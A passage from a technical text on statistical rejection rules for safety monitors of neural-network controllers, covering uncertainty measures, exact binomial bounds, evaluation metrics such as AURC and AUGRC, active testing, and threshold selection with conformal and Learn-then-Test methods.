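In an extension for online fraud, the rule also uses the amount of money at stake, so that a $5 purchase does not trigger a $50 investigation. A safety monitor could likewise account for the stakes, for instance by rejecting outputs more readily when a vehicle is moving fast.

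Logistic regression is another good choice for two measures. It estimates the probability of error as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = a + b · |m − 0.5| + c · σ.

Here m is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and training chooses a, b and c. Because the rule uses the distance from 0.5, it treats confident "safe" and "unsafe" answers alike. The output is a probability, so engineers can compare it with the cutoff from Chow's rule and change the cutoff later without retraining. They should not train the rule with balanced class weights, because these inflate the probabilities. On the pendulum, an output of 0.5 would then correspond to a real error probability of about 0.45%.

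### SPROUT

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, take the opposite approach and combine many uncertainty measures. Their monitor, SPROUT, can use nine kinds. Some use only the classifier's output, such as its highest class probability or its entropy. Others test whether the input resembles the training data, or whether the classifier gives nearby examples the same answer. The kinds that need the most computation run additional classifiers and measure how much they agree with the original.

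The version for labelled tabular data computes eleven numbers for each prediction, because it uses one of the measures in three forms. A random forest of 30 decision trees then accepts or rejects the prediction based on these numbers. To train the forest, Khokhar and colleagues ran nine types of classifier on 26 data sets, which gave more than 13 million examples of right and wrong predictions. They then tested the monitor on five other data sets and repeated the procedure with five different splits of the data.

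Because the forest does not use the original inputs, it can learn from the mistakes of many classifiers, which eases the shortage of errors, and then monitor a new classifier without retraining. However, many of the classifiers it learns from are far less accurate than a pendulum network, and some are wrong more than a fifth of the time. If the forest decides by simple majority, it rejects only predictions that it rates as more likely wrong than right, which is much too lenient for a predictor with an error rate of 0.45%.

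The best result was for a logistic regression classifier on network intrusion data. It was wrong on 22.63% of examples, and SPROUT rejected 22.64%, including every error. On Food-101, a set of food photos, the image version reduced the share of wrong predictions that got through from 16.69% to 3.28% for one network. The gains were small on two other image sets, of flowers and facial expressions. The version for classifiers trained without labels at least halved the share of errors that got through, but it missed many on one industrial data set.

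Khokhar and colleagues compared SPROUT with using no monitor, but not with a single threshold on the highest class probability at the same rejection rate, so the results do not show how much the extra measures add.

The importance scores of the measures suggest that the gains come mainly from the additional classifiers. In the version for labelled tables, the measures based on these classifiers account for 87% of the total importance, while the highest class probability and the entropy together account for 6%. For images, the shares are 59% and 33%. One of the additional classifiers for tables is XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees that is usually much more accurate on such data than logistic regression. SPROUT may catch the errors of a weak classifier mainly because a stronger one disagrees with it. In that case, engineers could use the stronger classifier as the predictor. The scores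 are only a rough guide, though, because a forest divides importance between measures that carry similar information.

SPROUT's additional classifiers also made classification about four times slower for labelled tables and five times slower for the other two versions. Slowing a 1.4-millisecond pendulum monitor by a factor of four might be acceptable, but not in a control loop that runs every 2 milliseconds.

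### When one threshold is enough

A single threshold is enough for a two-class network whose confidence and credibility come from its softmax output. These measures all rank predictions in the same order, so combining them in a more complex rule adds no information. Engineers can put the threshold on the network's probability, or on its raw score if rounding is a problem. They may want separate thresholds for "safe" and "unsafe" outputs if missed violations and false alarms differ in severity and the validation set contains enough of each.

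A single threshold is also the sensible default when the validation set contains only a few dozen errors, whichever uncertainty measure is used. For an ensemble or a Bayesian network, this means rejecting outputs whose average prediction is too close to 0.5. Logistic regression with the spread of the predictions as a second measure is a reasonable next step, because it has only three numbers to fit.

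A richer rule needs a measure that adds new information, such as the distance to known examples or the output of a different kind of model, and preferably hundreds of errors to learn from. Engineers should adopt it only if it catches more errors than the single threshold on fresh states at the same rejection rate. They should also check that it never accepts a prediction while rejecting another that is less uncertain on every measure, since flexible classifiers can do this when they have few errors to learn from.

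## Measuring how often the rule is wrong

Engineers measure a rule by running it on labelled test states that were not used to build it and counting the right and wrong predictions it accepts and rejects. When errors are rare, percentages calculated from these counts are much less reliable than they look.

### Why one rate is not enough

The two Bayesian monitors for the pendulum show how a single rate can be misleading. Bortolussi and colleagues report the first three figures in each row below, and the accepted-error rate can be calculated from them.

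| Method | Errors in 10,000 predictions | Detection rate | Rejection rate | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Variational inference | 28 | 83.8% | 1.5% | 0.046% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 97 | 96.7% | 9.7% | 0.035% |

The Hamiltonian version had a much higher detection rate, but its predictor made more than three times as many errors. As a result, the predictions this version accepted were only slightly more reliable, and it rejected over six times as many predictions.

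Rates computed over all errors can also hide poor detection of the dangerous ones. Suppose a test produces 40 false alarms and 5 missed violations, and the rule catches all the false alarms but only two of the missed violations. Its detection rate is 93% overall and 40% for missed violations.

Engineers also have to decide what to divide the number of missed violations by. If the rule accepted 9,463 predictions and the test contained 500 dangerous states, the three missed violations are 0.03% of accepted predictions but 0.6% of dangerous states. A report should give both figures, because adding easy, safe states to the test lowers the first and leaves the second unchanged.

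### The exact binomial bound

A rule that detects 90% of errors on average would catch all 12 errors in a sample of 12 about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Catching all 12 is therefore weak evidence that a rule's true detection rate is above 90%.

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, makes this precise. If the true detection rate is d and the errors are independent, the rule catches all n of them with probability dⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of d that makes this probability 5%:

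d = 0.05^(1/n).

| Errors caught | Detection rate in the test | 95% lower bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 47.3% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 77.9% |
| 45 of 45 | 100% | 93.6% |
| 44 of 45 | 97.8% | 89.9% |

To support a detection rate of 99%, the rule has to catch 299 errors without missing one. At the pendulum's error rate of 0.45%, engineers would need about 66,000 test states to find that many.

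The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the accepted-error rate. *ShiftGuard* points out that once the number of accepted cases is known, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution. If k of m accepted predictions are wrong, the upper bound U is the solution of

Σ C(m, j) · Uʲ · (1 − U)^(m − j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − U)^m = 0.05, and U is close to 3/m. The pendulum rule accepted 9,463 predictions without an error, which supports an accepted-error rate below about 0.032%.

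*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes this as the tightest possible bound of its kind. Simpler formulas based on the normal distribution fail when errors are rare. If 45 out of 45 errors are caught, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the detection rate were certain to be 100%. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends exact intervals when failures or samples are few. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that most statistical software can compute these intervals because their limits are quantiles of the beta distribution.

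Exact bounds are often somewhat wider than necessary, which is acceptable in a safety case. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) argues that reliability should take priority over narrow intervals in an interval method.

If engineers repeated the whole test many times on fresh data, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct. The 95% therefore describes the method, not the chance that this particular rule detects more than 93.6% of errors.

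The more bounds a report gives, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With two bounds, for example on missed violations and on false alarms, each would use 97.5% confidence. Detecting 45 out of 45 violations would then support a detection rate of at least 92.1%.

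### A better predictor is harder to test

Improving the predictor leaves fewer errors on which to test the rule. In one run on the cruise controller, the first network made 15 errors on the test set, and the rule rejected all of them. Bortolussi and colleagues then retrained the network with additional states that the rule had rejected. The new network made four errors, and the rule again rejected all of them. The lower bound on the monitor's detection rate fell from 81.9% to 47.3%, even though the monitor had improved.

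The upper bound on the accepted-error rate stayed at about 0.03% because it depends on the roughly 10,000 accepted predictions, not on the handful of errors. The bound is therefore a better basis for a safety claim when the predictor is very accurate.

A low error rate among accepted predictions is weak evidence that the rule helps. Even without a rule, four errors in 10,000 predictions would support an error rate below 0.092%. Engineers should also report this limit without the rule, so that readers can see how much the rule adds.

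### How large the test has to be

The number of test cases grows in inverse proportion to the error rate that engineers want to demonstrate. With no errors in the test, the requirements at 95% confidence are:

| Accepted-error rate to demonstrate | Accepted test cases without an error |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 36 million | about 108 million |

The last row is the limit from the earlier example of a monitor that accepts ten predictions a second.

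A computer can label states fast enough to make the middle row realistic. At dReal's speed, labelling 300,000 states would take about three days for the cruise controller and eight for the water tanks. Labelling the 108 million states would take roughly three and eight years on the same computer, although engineers could divide the work among many machines. They need labels only for the accepted predictions to measure the accepted-error rate, but for the rejected ones as well to measure the detection rate.

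A test planned for zero errors often fails even when the rule is good enough. Suppose the true accepted-error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit in the middle row. A test of 300,000 cases contains 1.5 errors on average and has only a 22% chance of containing none. Engineers who expect a few errors should plan a larger test that allows for them from the start. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, the corresponding numbers are about 300,000, 474,000, 630,000 and 775,000.

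*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) requires engineers to fix the size of the test before they see any results, because extending it later gives the rule a second chance to pass. If they started with 300,000 cases and extended the test to 474,000 when one error turned up, a rule exactly at the limit would pass the first stage 5% of the time and either stage about 7.6% of the time. Engineers who want to stop or continue depending on the outcome need a sequential method, which accounts for repeated looks at the data.

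The bound also assumes independent cases. The same paper warns that documents by the same author can break this assumption. States from a single run pose a similar problem for a monitor. At ten predictions a second, a 20-second run of the pendulum produces 200 predictions, many of them for nearly identical states. Engineers can instead take one random state from each run, or count each run as one trial, which fails if the rule accepts any missed violation in it.

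### Averages over several runs

The published pendulum result had an average of 45 errors per run over five runs, but the bound of 93.6% treats it as a single test with 45 errors. The average detection rate was 100%, so no run missed an error. The five runs had about 225 errors in total, and if these errors were independent, the bound would rise to 98.7%.

The five runs are not independent. For each run, Bortolussi and colleagues drew new training and calibration sets from the same 20,000 states, so any two training sets share about 70% of their contents. They used the same 10,000 test states every time, so all five networks could misclassify the same difficult state near the boundary, which would count as five errors.

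A bad run can also go unnoticed in an average. For the helicopter, the detection rate averaged 97.21% over five runs. All five may have had rates near 97%, or four may have had 100% and the fifth 86%. With an average of 57 errors, that rate gives 55.4 errors caught, which cannot go into the binomial formula because it is not a whole number. Engineers install one network with one rule, so they need the counts for that pair. Repeated runs still show how much the results vary when engineers retrain the network.

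### Summaries over all thresholds

The rates so far describe a rule with a fixed threshold. Researchers often want to compare uncertainty measures without fixing one, and they usually start from the risk-coverage curve, which plots the accepted-error rate against the acceptance rate as the threshold varies. On ImageNet, for example, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that at a 60% acceptance rate, a threshold on the softmax score gave an error rate of about 10%, while a threshold on dropout variance gave more than 20%.

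Three common measures reduce such a comparison to a single number:

- **AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average accepted-error rate over evenly spaced acceptance rates, as Franc and colleagues explain. Lower is better.
- **The ROC area for error detection** is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Higher is better, and random scores give 0.5.
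- **AUGRC**, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones. Lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed it as a replacement for AURC.

The ROC area ignores how many errors the predictor makes. AUGRC takes this into account through a simple formula, where a is the predictor's accuracy:

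AUGRC = (1 − ROC area) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)².

These measures can differ on which score is better. Suppose two scores each rank the same ten predictions from most to least confident, and two of the predictions are wrong. Score A puts the errors in 2nd and 10th place, and score B puts them in 5th and 6th.

| Predictions accepted | Errors accepted, A | Accepted-error rate, A | Errors accepted, B | Accepted-error rate, B |
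|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 1 | 13% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 11% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |

AURC is the average of each rate column. It is 0.203 for A and 0.149 for B, so B is better by this measure. A is better by ROC area, which is 9/16 for A and 8/16 for B. A is also better by AUGRC, which is 0.09 for A and 0.10 for B.

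A monitor that rejects only the least confident prediction would accept one error with A and two with B. B has the better AURC only because of its results when the monitor accepts four or fewer predictions, and a monitor that rejects at least 60% of predictions would rarely be useful.

The measures disagree because they weight errors differently. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. This weight grows without limit as G approaches 1. In a test of 10,000 predictions, an error in the most confident prediction counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC. A monitor that rejects the least confident 5% of predictions accepts both errors, and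 they are equally harmful, so neither weighting is right for it.

The choice of measure also affects published comparisons. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors scored better under AURC, mainly because the other method made a few very confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. A monitor's test data could contain similar cases, such as states that dReal could not settle, so engineers should examine the most confident errors one by one.

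Small test sets also make AURC harder to estimate. Zhou and colleagues cut large test sets into samples of 8 to 1,024 predictions and compared each sample's AURC with the value for the full set. The standard estimate is generally slightly biased, but it came closer to the full value as the samples grew. The weights of the most confident errors are the least certain, so one such error can considerably change the result for a small test set.

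Software packages can also give different values for the same predictions. In the example, averaging the accepted errors over the ten rows gives an AUGRC of 0.10 for A, while joining the points with straight lines gives the 0.09 from the formula. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports a similar effect for AURC. It also warns that pooling the predictions of five separately trained models gives a different AURC from averaging the five models' AURCs, because each model has its own confidence scale.

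Areas under curves are useful for choosing between uncertainty measures early in development, before anyone has set a threshold. A safety case concerns one rule at one threshold, its operating point, so it needs the counts at that point. Traub and colleagues similarly distinguish developing methods from evaluating an application.

### Choosing which states to test

Test results hold only when states occur in the same proportions as in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results for each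 animal by its share in Germany.

Weighting also allows engineers to test difficult states more often on purpose. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, start with a large pool of unlabelled cases and choose which ones to label at random, giving higher probabilities to cases where they expect errors. A plain average of the results would make the predictor look worse than it is. They therefore multiply the result of the m-th labelled case by

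v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1],

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels and q is the probability with which they chose that case. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, v is close to 1/(Nq). A case that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling then counts one-tenth as much.

The selection has to be random, and every case needs some chance of being chosen. Kossen and colleagues also advise against using the predictor's own scores to decide where errors are likely, except when computation is very limited. They prefer a second model, such as an ensemble, because its predictions can differ from the predictor's.

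A poor second model can make active testing worse than random sampling. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found this in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* on two image data sets, repeating each test 1,000 times with up to 500 labels. Their own method uses another model to predict labels for the whole pool, then corrects the resulting estimate with the real labels. It was more accurate than random sampling in nearly every comparison.

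For a safety monitor, a more accurate estimate of the error rate does not always give a better bound on it. Suppose 5% of accepted predictions lie close to the rejection threshold. Engineers label 10,000 of these and find eight errors, then label 10,000 of the remaining 95% and find none. The unweighted error rate is 8/20,000, or 0.04%. The correct estimate is 0.05 × 8/10,000, or 0.004%.

To get an upper bound, the engineers can compute a 97.5% bound for each group, weight each bound by its group's share, and add the results. The group near the threshold contributes 0.008% and the other contributes 0.035%, so the total is 0.043%. An ordinary random sample of 20,000 would probably have contained one error or none, giving a bound of 0.024% or 0.015% respectively. Most of the uncertainty comes from the large group in which the engineers found no errors, and extra tests near the threshold don't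 reduce that uncertainty.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests reducing the number of tests by proving part of the input space safe and testing only the rest. If the unproven part contains 5% of cases, the number of tests falls by a factor of 20, so demonstrating an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 15,000 cases instead of 300,000. Whether engineers can prove that a network is correct over a large region depends on the system and the size of the network.

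The confidence intervals that Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive for active testing are valid for large samples. If a sample contains no errors, the interval for the plain weighted estimate has zero width, which is also a fault of the normal formula. They also point out that the intervals in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) ignore the dependence between successive choices. Active testing is therefore most useful for finding errors and comparing rules, while a plain random sample with an exact bound is a safer basis for the final claim.

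### What a report on a rule should contain

- The exact versions of the predictor and the rule, the threshold, and confirmation that the engineers fixed all of them before looking at the test data.
- How the engineers chose the test states, how many they chose, whether the states are independent, and how their mix compares with the one expected in operation.
- The numbers of right and wrong predictions that the rule accepted and rejected, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" outputs.
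- The detection, rejection and accepted-error rates with exact one-sided bounds, both for all errors and for missed violations, and the predictor's error rate without the rule.
- The results of a single threshold on the network's own output at the same rejection rate.
- The counts for the network that will go into operation, with any other runs listed individually.
- The sampling probabilities and weights, if the engineers tested some states more often than others.

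## Setting a threshold that keeps errors under a limit

The exact binomial bound applies to a rule that engineers have already finished. Often they start instead with a limit on the accepted-error rate and look for the threshold that accepts the most predictions without exceeding it. Franc and colleagues analysed this problem as the bounded-improvement model. The optimal solution depends on the true error probabilities, which engineers can only estimate from labelled cases, and those cases may happen to be easy ones.

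A guarantee of this kind therefore needs two numbers, a limit α and a failure probability δ. If engineers repeated the procedure on many fresh samples of labelled cases, their chosen threshold would break the limit in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. These labelled cases, called calibration data as in conformal prediction, must be independent of the data used to train the predictor and the rule.

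### The penalty for trying several thresholds

Suppose the limit is 0.3% and δ is 5%. Engineers have 5,000 calibration cases, and one threshold accepts 4,000 of them with 4 errors. The observed error rate is 0.1%, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.23%. The upper bound is below the limit, so the threshold passes, provided the engineers picked it before they looked at the results.

Trying ten thresholds and keeping the one that looks best makes a 95% bound on the error rate too optimistic, because the best result is more likely to be a lucky one. Each threshold that is just over the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing. If all ten were just over the limit and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighboring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so the real chance is lower, but it is hard to say by how much.

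The Bonferroni correction avoids this question by dividing δ by the number of candidates, which is valid however strongly the results depend on one another. With ten candidates, the failure probability allowed for each is 0.5%. The upper bound for 4 errors in 4,000 then rises to about 0.31%, so the threshold now fails. With a thousand candidates, the bound would be about 0.47%.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search

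The algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017 reduces the penalty by testing only a few of the possible thresholds:

1. Sort the m calibration cases by confidence. The confidence of each case is a possible threshold.
2. Take the threshold in the middle of the remaining range and count the cases it accepts and the errors among them.
3. Compute the exact upper bound with failure probability δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
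4. If the bound is below the limit, try a looser threshold next. Otherwise try a stricter one.
5. Stop after k steps.

With 5,000 cases there are 13 steps, so the correction covers 13 thresholds instead of 5,000. The bound for 4 errors in 4,000 would be about 0.32%, which is still slightly too high.

The published algorithm returns the last threshold it tested, even if that one failed. Engineers should keep the loosest threshold that passed.

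The proof sketch also has a gap because it treats the k thresholds as fixed in advance, although each one depends on earlier results. The correction is still sufficient for a fixed grid of thresholds if the true error rate rises steadily as the threshold loosens. A search that made no mistakes would then follow a single path of k thresholds. A search can leave that path only by failing a good threshold or passing a bad one. After failing a good threshold, it moves only to stricter ones, which are also good. The first bad threshold it passes must therefore be on the path, and the correction covers all k thresholds on that path. This argument fails if the true error rate goes up and down.

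Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, using about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and another 25,000 to check it. They set δ to 0.1%. The results below are for ResNet-50, an image classifier that was then close to the state of the art. In the top-5 task, an answer is correct if the true class is among the five classes the network rates most probable.

| Task | Limit | Share accepted in the test | Error rate in the test |
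|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-5 | 1% | 38.1% | 0.85% |
| Top-5 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| Top-5 | 5% | 88.5% | 4.64% |
| Top-1 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| Top-1 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |

Every error rate stayed under its limit, and the correction required only a small margin. For the top-5 task with a 2% limit, the error rate on the images used to choose the threshold was 1.81%, which left about 0.2 percentage points to allow for chance. This was enough because the accepted images contained hundreds of errors. In the example with only 4 errors, the corrected bound is more than three times the observed rate.

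The number of cases also determines the lowest error limit that engineers can use. If a rule accepted 5,700 of 6,000 pendulum states and the network made no errors on them, the corrected bound at δ = 5% would be about 0.1%. The network's error rate without any rule is 0.45%, so with 6,000 states the method could certify at most a four- or fivefold improvement.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general approach. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit. The test computes a p-value, which for right-or-wrong predictions is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the limit. For 4 errors in 4,000 predictions and a limit of 0.3%, the p-value is about 0.75%. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold keeps the error rate within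 the limit.

With a Bonferroni correction for ten candidates, a threshold passes if its p-value is at most 0.5%, so this one fails, as before. The two calculations are equivalent, but the hypothesis-testing view lets us use better methods that statisticians have developed for handling many tests.

One of these is fixed sequence testing. Engineers order the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest. They test each one at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. Every threshold that passed is usable.

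The engineers don't need to correct for testing several thresholds. They test the thresholds in order and stop at the first failure, so they can choose one whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%.

The table shows the first five of ten candidates, with invented results on 5,000 calibration cases:

| Cases accepted | Errors | 95% bound, fixed order | 99.5% bound, Bonferroni |
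|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% | 0.26% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.25% |
| 3,500 | 2 | 0.18% | 0.26% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.23% | 0.31% |
| 4,400 | 8 | 0.33% | 0.42% |

With the fixed order, the first four thresholds pass and the fifth fails, so the engineers can use the fourth, which accepts 80% of cases. With the Bonferroni correction, they would have to use the third, which accepts 70%.

Engineers need to choose the starting threshold carefully. At a limit of 0.3%, a threshold that accepts fewer than 998 cases fails even if it makes no errors, so if they began with one that accepts 500, they would stop at once and have no threshold to use. A single very confident mistake can also end the sequence early, because the first threshold has to accept about 1,600 cases to pass with one error. Engineers can use the validation set on which they trained the rule to choose a sensible starting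 point. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that engineers who are unsure start from several points in the order and divide δ among them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested their method on ImageNet with a limit of 15% and δ of 10%, using 5,000 images to choose the threshold and 45,000 to check it. They used 1,001 thresholds on the largest class probability, left out those that accepted fewer than 25 images, and repeated the test on 100 random splits. Across their experiments, fixed sequence testing was much better than Bonferroni at finding usable thresholds. A third approach, which computes one bound that holds for all thresholds simultaneously, performed poorly.

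The method can also enforce several limits at once. A developer might want an accepted-error rate below 0.3% and also want the rule to accept missed violations in fewer than 1% of dangerous states. For each threshold, the engineers compute one p-value per limit and use the larger. A threshold that breaks either limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the second limit requires no further correction. However, the calibration data must include enough dangerous states. The engineers would need at least 299 dangerous states to support the 1% limit, even if the rule accepted no missed violations.

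### Why a 95% region can be wrong more than 5% of the time

If an engineer computes 95% prediction regions with conformal prediction and accepts only the predictions whose region contains a single label, more than 5% of the accepted predictions can be wrong. The 5% limit applies to all predictions, so the error rate among the accepted ones can be as high as 5% divided by the share accepted. If half the regions have one label, that is 10%.

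To keep accepted errors under 0.3% when 80% of regions have one label, the engineer would have to set ε to 0.24%. Even this would hold only on average over calibration sets. For a particular calibration set of h cases, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give a correction. To keep the overall error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ, the engineer should compute the regions at the lower level

ε′ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h)).

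With 6,000 calibration cases and δ = 5%, the reduction is 1.6 percentage points, so regions meant to have an error rate of 5% need a level of 3.4%. For an ε of 0.24%, the corrected level would be negative, and making it positive would take about 260,000 cases.

The paper's final formula for single-label regions also appears to contain a mistake. It divides the lower level ε′ by the share of such regions, but the derivation justifies dividing only ε. In the 6,000-case example with 80% single-label regions and no empty ones, the correct bound is 6.25%, while the printed formula gives about 4.3%.

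The correction is so large because its size doesn't depend on how common errors are. The exact binomial bound accounts for the error count varying much less when errors are rare, so 4 errors in 4,000 accepted cases can support a limit of 0.3%. For a safety monitor, counting errors among accepted predictions directly is better than deriving their rate from the regions.

### Conformal prediction applied to the rejection rule

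Bortolussi and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the rejection rule itself. The modified rule rejected a prediction only if "error" was the sole plausible label. It accepted the prediction if "correct" was also plausible or if neither label was.

Bortolussi and colleagues call this strategy "risky" because it limits how often correct predictions are rejected, but not how often errors are missed. It can reject a correct prediction only if the prediction's region leaves out "correct", which happens with probability at most ε. But it accepts an erroneous prediction whenever its region includes both labels.

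The modified rule matched the initial rule's detection rate for ε from 3% to 11% on the helicopter and from 5.7% to 10% on the artificial pancreas. The lowest ε in each range reduced rejections the most. In the run that Bortolussi and colleagues tabulate, the initial helicopter rule detected about 96% of errors and rejected 6.75% of predictions. Retraining alone reduced the rejection rate to 4.52%, but detection fell to 94%. At ε = 3%, the modified rule should reject at most about 3.5% of predictions on average, including both needless rejections and errors caught.

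The detection rate falls when ε is too small or too large. When ε is very small, most regions contain both labels, so the rule accepts errors. When ε is large, more regions exclude the label "error", and the rule accepts those predictions too. The best value lies in between and differs between systems; for the pendulum it was about 8%. Engineers who search for it need to correct for testing multiple candidates, as with any other threshold.

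A safety monitor would normally need the opposite strategy, which accepts a prediction only if "correct" is the sole plausible label. This strategy can miss an error only if the region leaves out "error", so on average it detects at least 1 − ε of errors. At ε = 5% on the pendulum, with a rejection rate of 5.37%, the accepted-error rate would be at most about 0.024%. However, the strategy would also reject an unknown number of correct predictions. The calibration data must contain at least 19 errors, because with fewer, the p-value of "error" can never fall to 5% and the rule would reject everything.

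### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends these ideas to losses that vary in size and to predictions that consist of several labels.

Selecting cases creates a problem for conformal methods because an accepted new case is no longer exchangeable with all the calibration cases, only with those that the same rule would accept. Even that requires the rule to treat the new case and the calibration cases alike. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) describes two ways to handle this. The first includes the new case when computing the acceptance threshold, which preserves exchangeability but requires repeating the calculation for every new case. The second computes all thresholds once and adds a safety margin.

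Xu and colleagues tested both methods on detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Clinicians had graded over 35,000 photographs of retinas on a five-step scale of severity. For each accepted photograph, the system outputs a set of plausible grades, and the loss depends on how far the true grade is from that set. The settings were probably the same as in their CIFAR-10 test, which required the system to accept at least 70% of images and keep the average loss among them below 0.1. With the second method, the average loss was 0.0931 to 0.0937, depending on δ.

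The error rate is under the limit, but the system achieved this with sets that contained 2.57 of the five grades on average. A clinician would often learn only that the disease is somewhere between mild and severe, for example. For a monitor with two labels, a set that contains both is no help.

The result also fits poorly with the safety margin that Xu and colleagues describe. With about 5,900 calibration images and those settings, the margin should have kept the average loss near 0.07 or lower. The experiments may have used a smaller margin than the one in the proof. The proof's margin, like the correction for conformal regions, does not shrink when losses are rare, so it would be far too large for a limit of 0.3%.

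*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) avoids estimating the acceptance rate separately. It assigns each calibration case 0 if the rule rejects it, and its loss minus α if the rule accepts it. The average loss among accepted cases is below α exactly when the average of these numbers is below 0. With 4 errors in 4,000 accepted cases and α = 0.3%, each error contributes 0.997 and each correct prediction −0.003. The total is −8, so the average loss among accepted cases is below α. The certificate covers every threshold in a grid and accounts for the value of an accepted prediction and the penalty for a rejection.

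Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, uses a hypothesis test to decide whether to accept each new case. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends it from right-or-wrong errors to losses between 0 and 1, and replaces p-values with e-values. For each new case, the method uses the calibration data to compute a non-negative number E such that the average of E times the unknown loss L is at most 1. The rule accepts if E is at least 1/α, where α is the limit on the average loss over all cases, with rejected cases counted as zero loss. For every accepted case, αE is at least 1, so the counted loss is never more than αE · L, which is at most α on average.

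The result limits the loss per prediction, counting rejected predictions as zero. Bai and Jin recommend this measure when there is a fixed limit on the total risk. It suits limits stated per hour, because the allowed loss per prediction doesn't depend on how many predictions the rule accepts. It does not limit the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. A rule that accepts 10% of predictions could meet a 0.3% limit even if 3% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

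Bai and Jin's second measure averages the loss over the accepted cases in a batch. This is closer to the accepted-error rate, and it suits choosing drug candidates from a large library, which is one of their applications. A live monitor has to decide on each state as it arrives, so its batch size is one. The second measure is then identical to the first and gives no additional protection. A fixed threshold from Learn then Test suits a monitor better, because one calibration covers all later predictions.

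### Single inputs, subgroups and changed data

These guarantees all apply to averages, so none of the methods gives the probability that the prediction for one particular state is wrong.

The same problem is larger in subgroups. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 accepted cases come from states near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and all 4 errors are among them. The error rate in this group is 2%, with an upper bound of about 4.5%, although the threshold meets the 0.3% limit overall. A system that spends a long time near the boundary would have an error rate well above 0.3%.

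Engineers can set a separate limit for each group if every group has enough data. For five groups and a total δ of 5%, each group needs at least 1,533 accepted cases without an error to support a 0.3% limit. The groups should depend on something the monitor can observe, such as the vehicle's speed or operating mode. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that when groups are defined by the true label, users cannot count the empty regions in each group during operation, so they cannot work out the error rate of the single-label regions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies per-group limits for systems that answer questions in text.

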